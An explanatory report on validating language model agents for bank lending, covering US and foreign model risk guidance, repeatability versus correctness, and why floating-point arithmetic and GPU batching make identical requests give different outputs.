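# Reproducibility and the validation of language model agents for regulated decisions

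## Model validation and language model agents: the background

Model validation means checking that a model is sound and fit for its stated use. In banks, validators are independent of the people who built the model. The practice developed around statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Banks are now also turning to language model agents, programs in which a language model works through a case in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it decides or acts. Lending is an obvious use. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, lists credit decisions first among the everyday uses of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026.

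Suppose that such an agent refuses a loan application on Monday. On Tuesday a validator submits the same application, with the same documents and instructions, and the agent approves it. The applicant may be so close to the bank's limit that two competent underwriters would also disagree. The credit bureau may have updated its file overnight, or the supplier may have replaced the language model with a newer version. Monday's refusal may also be a mistake of a kind that occurs once in a thousand runs. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the validator cannot tell from the two decisions alone which one applies.

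Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports a milder version of this. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through Claude Opus 5, a commercial model hosted by Anthropic, for a total of 960 runs. In 959 of them, the model returned its usual verdict for the case. In the remaining run, it changed a clear credit approval to "refer", citing a plausible reason, a single missed payment on the applicant's file. Han presents this as a counterexample and does not estimate a rate from it. A single deviation shows that the verdict can change between runs, but it is very little evidence of how often that happens.

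### What a model is to a bank, and who checks it

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three federal agencies issued jointly in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and plain rule-based software, and the agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank bases a decision on a model's output, either because the model is wrong or because the bank uses a sound model for a purpose it was not built for.

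*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* describes a validator's daily work as reconciling specifications with implementations, probing boundaries, testing the analysis of outcomes and writing up findings. For a credit model, this might mean recomputing a sample of scores from the documented formula, entering absurd incomes to see where the model breaks, and comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults.

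The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) gives the fullest explanation of why someone other than the developers should validate a model, even though the developers know it best. It is a copy of guidance from 2011 that the 2026 text has since replaced. Its standard is "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Developers have a stake in the result. So do the business managers who use the model, and they are less likely to question an error that works in their favour. A validator also needs to understand both the technique and the line of business, and needs enough standing to get a model changed or withdrawn. The 2026 guidance emphasises the rigour of the review more than organisational structure, but the agencies still want reviewers who are independent enough to be objective.

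The person demonstrating an agent chooses how many times to run it and which runs to show. A developer who has seen ten approvals and one refusal can truthfully show an approval and leave out the refusal.

### A scorecard beside an agent

A credit scorecard assigns points or weights to facts about the applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. Given the same facts, it returns the same score. Han built a closely related model, a logistic regression on five variables from a dataset of home equity credit applications published by the scoring company FICO. The policy was to approve scores below 0.45, refer those from 0.45 up to 0.55, and deny the rest. The model gave one applicant a score of 0.5580, a denial, in all ten runs.

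Even here, only reruns of the same version are sure to give the same result. When Han refitted the model on more data, with the code and cutoffs unchanged, the same applicant scored 0.5488 and the decision became "refer". A validator can handle this because the bank keeps both versions, reruns whichever one made the decision, and uses the weights to see what changed the score.

According to *Recursive Governance*, a bank can know a traditional model's inputs, transformations and outputs when it registers the model. An agent leaves no such compact object to keep, because its effective computation includes the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls, the code that coordinates them and the random choices of the language model. Identical prompts may therefore lead to different sequences of actions.

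### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit marks a likelier next token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

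Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability goes to tokens other than the most likely one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

If a model must answer with a single token, "approve" or "deny", and we ignore all other tokens, only the gap between the two logits matters. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a paper on racial bias in mortgage decisions, uses this gap to measure the model's confidence. The figures below follow from the formula.

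| Logit gap in favour of "approve" | Chance of "approve" at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.1 | Chance that two runs at T = 1 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 9.0% |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always takes that token and makes no random draw. Greedy decoding returns "approve" in both rows of the table, so it hides whether "approve" was barely or clearly the most probable token for an applicant.

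Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw as a source of variation between the two loan decisions, but they could still differ. The logits can shift slightly between runs for numerical reasons related to how providers process many requests together, and such a shift can reverse a gap of 0.1 between logits far more easily than a gap of 3. The setting is also not always available. When Han asked Claude Opus 5 for temperature zero, the service returned an error.

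Real answers are longer than one token, which gives repeated runs more chances to differ. Models usually write out some reasoning before the verdict, and each token becomes input for the next. If two runs had a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they would stay identical over 300 tokens only about 74% of the time. After the first difference, the two runs are continuing different texts. Many such differences are harmless changes of wording, but some affect the decision. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, a 2025 paper with two loan tasks, some models' answers varied even when the applicant and the wording of the request stayed the same, while the answers of two of Google's Gemma models varied mainly with the applicant. The models tested are now old, but the test is still a good one.

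### The agent's loop

An agent runs this process in a loop. The program sends the model the case, its instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, for example to fetch a credit report. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

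Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, studied agents of this kind on invented compliance alerts. They could check a sanctions list, look up a customer profile and fetch a risk score, and within five turns they had to return "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". Khatchadourian writes one run as an ordered list,

$$\tau = [(t_1, a_1, r_1), \ldots, (t_L, a_L, r_L)],$$

where each $t$ is the name of a tool, $a$ the arguments the agent passed to it and $r$ the result that came back. This list is the agent's path. Its length $L$ can differ from one run to the next, since the model decides what to look up and when to stop.

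A small difference in text can become a difference in evidence. If a lending agent checks an applicant's employment on Monday and skips the check on Tuesday, the final decisions rest on different facts, and no setting applied to the last model call will correct that. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, start from the conventional model of a processing step, $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, in which the same state $s_k$ and the same input $x_k$ always give the same next state. A language model step breaks that assumption. They propose asking which differences carry over into later processing, rather than whether two outputs are identical. They count two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next stage uses.

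This is attractive for lending because two credit memos don't need to match word for word. Someone still has to decide which properties must match, which is harder than it sounds. The loan amount and the decision surely must, and the reasons probably must too, since a lender that refuses an applicant has to explain why.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People who call an agent "reproducible" or "auditable" may have any of several things in mind. The table separates them.

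| Property | What it means for the lending agent |
|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input gives exactly the same output every time, under stated conditions |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs of one application agree with some measured frequency, at a stated level such as the decision or the path |
| Correctness | The decision is right by the bank's policy or some other sound reference |
| A complete record | The bank holds the inputs, settings, tool calls, results and outputs of the run that made the decision |
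| Explainability | Someone can establish what in fact led to the decision |

Determinism and repeatability are the two terms closest in meaning. A validator can measure repeatability by counting matching runs, but no finite number of them proves determinism, which is a claim about every future run. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43% of the time. A validator who stops at three runs will therefore usually see perfect agreement from such an agent. Establishing determinism also requires some knowledge of how the software and hardware compute the answer.

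Neither property is much evidence that a decision is correct. Han gave 32 of the FICO applications to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, five times each at temperature zero. The five complete outputs were identical for every application, a perfect score for repeatability. But the model approved all 32 applicants, while Han's logistic regression, which stood in for the bank's historical model, denied 12 and referred another ten. The regression can be wrong, and a disagreement over one application would mean little, but approving everyone does not distinguish between applicants by credit risk.

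That was a weak model, but the problem also occurs in stronger ones. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four larger models as agents on 200 questions that required looking things up, with ten runs per question. On between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs and its majority answer was still wrong. Some of these were scoring errors, in which a correct answer was rejected because it came in an unexpected form; Mehta puts that share at about 30% among the hardest questions. The rest were real errors, and rerunning the agent would not have exposed them. The agents were right more often on questions where their paths varied little, so agreement between runs is a reason for more confidence in an answer, but it does not replace a check against something outside the agent.

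The record of an agent's run can also fail where it is most needed. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the program rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed between runs and left the lists of tool results empty. The decisions and tool names survived, so a reviewer could still count how often they repeated, but could no longer check whether the evidence supported the agents' conclusions.

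A full record is not an explanation either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* includes a pair of loan applications with the same income, debts and credit score of 584, one in flawless English and one full of errors. The model reached opposite decisions. Both answers mentioned the low credit score, but it was the same in both applications and so cannot explain the difference. A bank could keep every word of either run and find nothing wrong. The influence of the applicant's English became visible only because somebody changed the English and kept everything else the same. Conversely, Han points out that a bank may have a faithful explanation for refusing a mortgage but have lost the system it would need to reconstruct the refusal.

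### What a validator needs to know

The Monday refusal and the Tuesday approval raise several questions, and repeating the application a hundred times would answer only some of them. The larger question for a bank is what evidence would justify an independent validator in accepting such an agent for a stated use, and with what limits on its authority. Supervisory texts explain the purpose of validation, though supervisors wrote much of this guidance with other models in mind. Numerical analysis can explain why identical requests produce different results, and experiments on single model calls and repeated runs of whole agents measure how often this happens. Recorded decisions make it possible to re-examine a particular applicant's case, and tests of stated reasons check whether the explanation that applicant received was the true one. The remaining source of evidence is experience with systems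 in use, the only one that involves real customers.

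## What bank supervisors ask of validation

For fifteen years, validators at US banks worked mainly from SR 11-7, guidance known by the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with shorter guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve numbers the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, but stated that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

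The agencies have withdrawn the most detailed official account of validation in the United States, but it is still the best place to start because the newer texts keep its main ideas with less explanation.

### The 2011 guidance

The agencies wanted people with no stake in the result to validate models. The 2011 guidance still let developers and users do part of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further work. The agencies judged independence more by actions and outcomes than by reporting lines. One sign that validators had enough influence was a record of models that the bank had changed because of their findings. Under this approach, the developers of a lending agent could supply the results of a thousand repeated runs. The validator would still have to choose some applications and run them separately, because developers can easily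 select favourable runs.

The first of validation's three core elements was conceptual soundness, which concerns the quality of the model's design and construction. A validator reviews the evidence behind the choice of method, data and variables, and compares the model with alternatives. In a scorecard, each variable has a weight that the validator can inspect and a reason for being included. A language model has billions of weights, and no single weight represents income or missed payments, so most of the evidence about a lending agent has to come from tests of its behaviour.

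The 2011 guidance recommends sensitivity analysis and stress testing. Sensitivity analysis makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the outputs move within an expected range, since a large jump suggests an unstable model. Stress testing uses extreme values to find out where the model stops working. A validator can assume that a scorecard gives the same output for the same input, but has to check this first for an agent. Suppose an agent approves a certain applicant in 90% of runs and refuses in the other 10%. Two runs on the identical application will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the validator reformats the applicant's address, runs the agent once more and gets a different decision, the new format may not be the cause. The validator therefore needs to run both versions of the application many times and compare the approval rates. The guidance lists stability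 and reliability among the measures of a model's quality, but it discusses stability mainly as a response to changed inputs and conditions.

Ongoing monitoring, the second element, begins when the bank starts using the model. It includes process verification, which checks that the incoming data are still accurate, that only approved staff can alter the code and that the bank logs every change. A bank can do all this for an agent's program, tools and instructions. But if the language model runs on a supplier's servers, the bank depends on the supplier to offer fixed versions and announce any changes.

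Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing one model's outputs with another's. Han benchmarked Llama 3.2 3B against a logistic regression and found that the language model approved every applicant. The agencies warned that a benchmark is only another prediction, so disagreement does not prove the model wrong, and close agreement can give a bank false comfort.

Banks also had to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Overrides that are frequent or that consistently improve results often indicate that the model needs revision. If an agent's answers vary, a loan officer who dislikes a refusal can override it by submitting the same application again and keeping the second answer. This will not appear in the bank's override statistics unless the bank logs both runs.

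The third element, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model. If a scorecard puts the chance of default at 5% for each of 1,000 borrowers, the bank should expect about 50 defaults. If the borrowers default independently, the number will fall between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time, so the bank would need to explain 80 defaults.

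An agent that returns only "approve" or "refuse" makes no forecast that a validator could test in this way. The bank can compare the default rate among approved applicants with its target, but, as with a scorecard, it cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Loans can also take years to default, so the supplier may have replaced the language model several times before the back-test of a lending agent is complete. For models with long horizons, the agencies recommended supplementing back-testing with early-warning measures that start soon after launch.

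If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the bank could not complete the necessary validation before first use, for example because it had too little data, it was to document that fact, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. All of this also applied to models bought from vendors.

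### What changed in April 2026

The 2026 guidance keeps the three elements and effective challenge, but ties the amount of work more closely to materiality. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may limit its work to listing the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. The overall risk also depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

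Banks should also assess these risks in aggregate, including the risk that several models rely on the same data or methods. This would matter a good deal for agents because a bank could easily build its lending, fraud and complaints agents on one language model, and a bad update would then affect all of them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The guidance no longer calls for a yearly review of every model. The timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it monitors the model's limitations more closely and considers controls such as restricting its use. For models whose theory is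 hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical. This is a sensible allowance for machine learning, and it would have suited language models as well.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive a vendor model's code, data or methodology. They still describe it as sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor it in use. A bank could test a commercial language model's performance itself, but it would have trouble understanding the development data because suppliers disclose little about what they used for training.

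The OCC withdrew several other texts on the same day, including its handbook for examiners on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance.

The guidance has changed at least as much in force as in content. In 2011 the agencies wrote that all banks should make their internal policies consistent with the guidance and its "supervisory expectations". The Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which carries the new text, comes with a statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

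*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, questions the non-binding label. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though the agencies had called it guidance. That finding gives the article limited support, because the Act determines which agency texts must go to Congress for review, and its definition of a rule includes statements of policy that bind nobody. The article argues more convincingly that an examiner worried about a bank's safety can still ask how the bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, whether or not any guidance covers those agents.

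### Would an agent count as a model?

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote to the definition of a model, on the grounds that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". They did not argue that an agent falls outside the definition, and the footnote itself refers to "generative AI and agentic AI models". Whether an agent meets the definition still matters, because the agencies could drop the exclusion once these systems are no longer new. A bank may also have copied the definition into its own policies without the footnote.

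Most of the definition fits a lending agent. The language model inside it is a complex quantitative method, and it rests on statistics, since its developers fitted it to data. The requirement that a model produce "quantitative estimates" is harder to meet, because a lending agent produces a decision, such as "refuse", and a paragraph of reasons.

A scorecard also produces a category in the end, when the bank applies a cutoff to an estimate of credit risk. The agent's "refuse" comes from estimates of which word comes next in a text, which are a different quantity from credit risk, even if they are related to it. An agent that wrote "probability of default: 7%" in its memo would meet the definition more clearly, although its 7% might be a much worse estimate than the scorecard's.

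On balance, an agent that decides loans seems to count as a model, because the bank relies on it to judge whether people will repay, as it did with the scorecard the agent replaces. An agent that only drafts letters to customers does not seem to count. This classification is arguable, but it mattered less under the 2011 guidance. That guidance's definition of a model also required a quantitative output, but a footnote stated that more qualitative approaches should have a rigorous control process too.

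Making an agent deterministic would not be enough to bring it under the exclusion for rule-based software, even though that exclusion covers deterministic processes. A language model that always gives the same answer is still a statistical model, as a scorecard is.

The guidance can also apply to only part of a system. For example, an agent might request a score from the bank's scorecard, read the applicant's bank statements and then decide whether to lend. The guidance applies to the scorecard, which is a traditional statistical model, but not to the agent, which can ignore the score. A bank could therefore validate the scorecard thoroughly and still know very little about how the agent makes lending decisions.

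For anything outside the guidance's scope, the footnote's only direction is that a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. This gives banks a reason to apply controls to a lending agent, but the footnote does not specify a test for validators to run or a threshold to apply.

### The promised request for information

In the April bulletin, the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites public comment and does not change any rule by itself, but it is often the first step towards new guidance.

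The agencies do not appear to have issued the request for information yet. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, described it as planned in July. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a post by the software vendor CIMCON, notes that the agencies have published no timeline. The executive summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, issued in November, cited the April bulletin but did not mention a request for information.

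### The OCC's framework for examiners

OCC Bulletin 2026-54, dated 4 November 2026, comes closest to a federal text on validating agents. It is addressed to the examiners who inspect banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC says the document will change with the technology. It also discloses that it prepared the text with the help of super intelligence and that a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. Because the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI, the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

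The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. An agent's technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars, and two components appear under more than one pillar.

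| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human involvement; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
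| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance; human involvement; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives more detail on the components. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is and is not for, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For the lending agent, this document might allow approvals up to a certain amount and require a loan officer to decide every refusal. A validator needs this document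 more than any other, because they cannot test whether an agent is fit for its use until someone has defined that use.

The components come with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. When classifying a use, a bank could weigh factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers, the agent's autonomy and permissions, and how far anyone can explain the result. An agent that issues refusals directly to applicants would rank high on most of these factors. The same agent would rank lower if it only prepared a memo for an underwriter, even with the same language model and error rate.

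The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and has the practical ability to intervene. Either may miss errors caused by variation between runs. For instance, a loan officer who reviews only refusals will never see an applicant the agent approved by mistake.

The component on model risk management covers non-determinism. In Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for SI, and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to each use. Relevant factors include how serious the consequences could be, how quickly the system changes, whether it is non-deterministic, and whether it depends on a vendor's model or on one that its developer keeps updating. The OCC has therefore linked agents again to model risk management,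 from which they were excluded in April, but only as a source of ideas.

"Adapt" could mean more validation work or less. One bank might decide that an agent whose outputs vary needs many runs per application and a fresh validation after each update. Another might decide that an agent that changes every month can't sensibly go through full validation, and use light monitoring instead. Both could cite the same wording. The first reading fits the framework's main principle better, at least for lending, because higher consequences may warrant more independent validation.

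Metrics and thresholds for performance monitoring may reflect how much variation the bank expects, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Rare events take many test runs to find. If an agent makes a certain serious mistake once in a thousand runs, a validator needs about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year would see it about 100 times. Banks have to rely on monitoring after launch to catch mistakes this rare, because enough testing before launch would be too expensive.

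The OCC does not fix how much testing a bank must do. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. The OCC groups testing with documentation and auditability under assurance, the pillar about evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". A test report from before launch would be weak evidence of that if the agent's supplier has since changed the language model. Testing is a separate matter from which records the bank must keep and whether it must be able to repeat a decision exactly.

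Almost every provision in the framework is permissive. A bank "may" document, classify or test, and it needs no separate risk appetite for SI. A validator therefore can't cite the framework as a requirement. It is useful as a guide to the subjects an OCC examiner could raise, and Morrison Foerster also recommends reading it that way.

### State examiners

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, published a playbook for inspecting AI in September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), in American Banker, the playbook contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook will reach many that have little reason to consult the April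 guidance. These banks are also the most likely to buy a finished lending agent from a vendor and the least likely to employ someone who can test it.

Some state officials want binding rules. State attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasted their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

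### Outside the United States

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and the treatment of agents is an example. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model covers both qualitative and quantitative outputs, so an agent that returns the word "refuse" fits it without the difficulty that arises under the US definition. British supervisors also expect a bank to satisfy itself that vendor models meet the validation standards it applies to its own.

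Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A Canadian bank should therefore expect to validate a lending agent under the same programme as its scorecards. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed guidelines on AI risk management that are separate from any guidance on models and explicitly cover generative AI and agents.

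Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act is legislation, with fines for breaches. It classes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. The systems must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. This consistency requirement comes closer to a demand for repeatability than anything in the US texts, but an agent whose answers varied between runs could still comply if its error rate stayed within the threshold.

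These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring, so a European bank that deploys a lending agent now has about a year before it must meet the Act's requirements on testing and consistency.

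In the United States, the three federal texts compare as follows on the points that matter most for an agent.

| Text | Force | Variation and repeatability | Testing | Vendor models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance | Supervisory expectations; withdrawn in April 2026 | Stability and reliability, mainly when inputs or conditions change | Sensitivity analysis, extreme values and back-testing; review at least yearly | Same validation as for in-house models |
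| 2026 guidance | No criticism for non-compliance; excludes generative and agentic AI | Reliability and acceptable ranges of performance | Rigour depends on complexity and materiality; no fixed interval | Bank should understand design, data and performance, and monitor the model in use |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Resource for examiners; no expectations for banks | Non-determinism is a reason to adapt model risk management | Range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on materiality | Has its own component; reliance on third parties is another reason to adapt |

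## Why identical requests give different outputs

The OCC's framework treats non-determinism as a reason to adapt model risk management. How a bank should adapt it depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose a bank sends a loan application to the same version of a language model twice, with identical text and the temperature set to zero so that the software makes no random draw. The two answers can still differ, because computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

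### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format like scientific notation. Each number has a fixed count of significant digits, the mantissa, and an exponent that sets its scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article that much of the later work builds on, illustrates the format with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but three digits can only hold 1,250. The computer rounds like this after every addition, so the order of the additions affects what it loses:

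$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to $10^{20}$, because the mantissa has too few digits to hold it. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also took four numbers and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

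Language models usually run in low-precision number formats. One common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number, 7 of them for the mantissa. FP16 also uses 16 bits but gives the mantissa 10, and FP32 uses 32 bits with a mantissa of 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

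### Why the order changes between runs

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. A kernel, a small program for the GPU, divides each operation among the cores. A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. To add 100 numbers, one core can add them all, or five cores can add 20 each and a final step can add the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but their totals may differ because of rounding.

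A common explanation for varying outputs is the timing of the GPU's cores. If each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues likewise attribute the order of summation to how the GPU schedules its threads. In his blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, named after the Thinking Machines article, Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed this explanation "like many others" until he read the article.

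Thinking Machines Lab points out that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives results identical to the last bit, even though many cores share the work. The kernels in a typical forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, contain no atomic adds and combine their subtotals in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return identical outputs.

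Providers group different customers' requests into batches because a GPU is much more efficient when it handles many requests together. The requests in each batch vary, and the batch size depends on traffic. The kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the result for the same request. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows have no effect on the first, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. Very large inputs magnified the gap, and running the script again gave the same gap.

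A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most fast kernels are not batch-invariant, so if an applicant's file shares a GPU with three other requests on Monday and with 40 on Tuesday, the logits can differ slightly, and the bank cannot see why. No information passes between customers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the difference comes from the order of the sums for the applicant's own tokens, regardless of what the other requests contain.

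*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), from the makers of the serving software SGLang, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of non-determinism. Models that run on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

Kernels are not always deterministic, though. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, sent one prompt at a time to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100 GPU with greedy decoding. Four runs produced two different texts. The variation disappeared when they turned off the default attention kernel, from Nvidia's cuDNN library, but they did not establish what inside the kernel caused it. Server load is still the best explanation for most variation in hosted models, but a bank that runs its own model can't assume that processing requests one by one will make it deterministic.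 It has to repeat a request on its own machines and compare the results.

### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Many of a language model's operations process each number separately, and batch size normally doesn't affect them. But normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention involve reductions, which combine many numbers into one. While a model is generating text, each request in the batch contributes one new token at a time, so 40 requests give the kernels 40 rows of numbers. During prefill, when the model first reads a prompt, one request can contribute hundreds or thousands of rows.

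Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token so that they stay within a manageable range. In a common version called RMSNorm, the model computes

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

where $x$ is a row of $d$ numbers and $w$ is a row of learned weights. The reduction is the sum of squares. In a large batch, each core takes whole rows and adds up the squares of each row in a fixed order. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and combines their subtotals afterwards. The same row can then produce a slightly different sum.

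In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Kernels usually cut the output into square tiles and assign each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the software may split each sum among several cores, a method called split-K. Batch size can also affect which hardware instructions the kernel uses. GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and the instructions for different block sizes may add in different orders. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

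Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. The model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. It compares the current token with every key, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. For a loan file, this sum may run over thousands of tokens. With only one new token per request, a small batch leaves most cores idle unless the kernel also splits the earlier tokens among them. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a four-way split gives each core 250. On a busier server, the kernel might use a two-way split, giving each core 500, and the different grouping could change the last digits of the total.

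A large model repeats these operations in dozens of layers, and each layer passes its small differences on to the next. Engineers can prevent these differences by writing kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, though such kernels run somewhat more slowly. The *batch invariance* documentation page for vLLM, another open-source serving program, describes a setting that turns them on.

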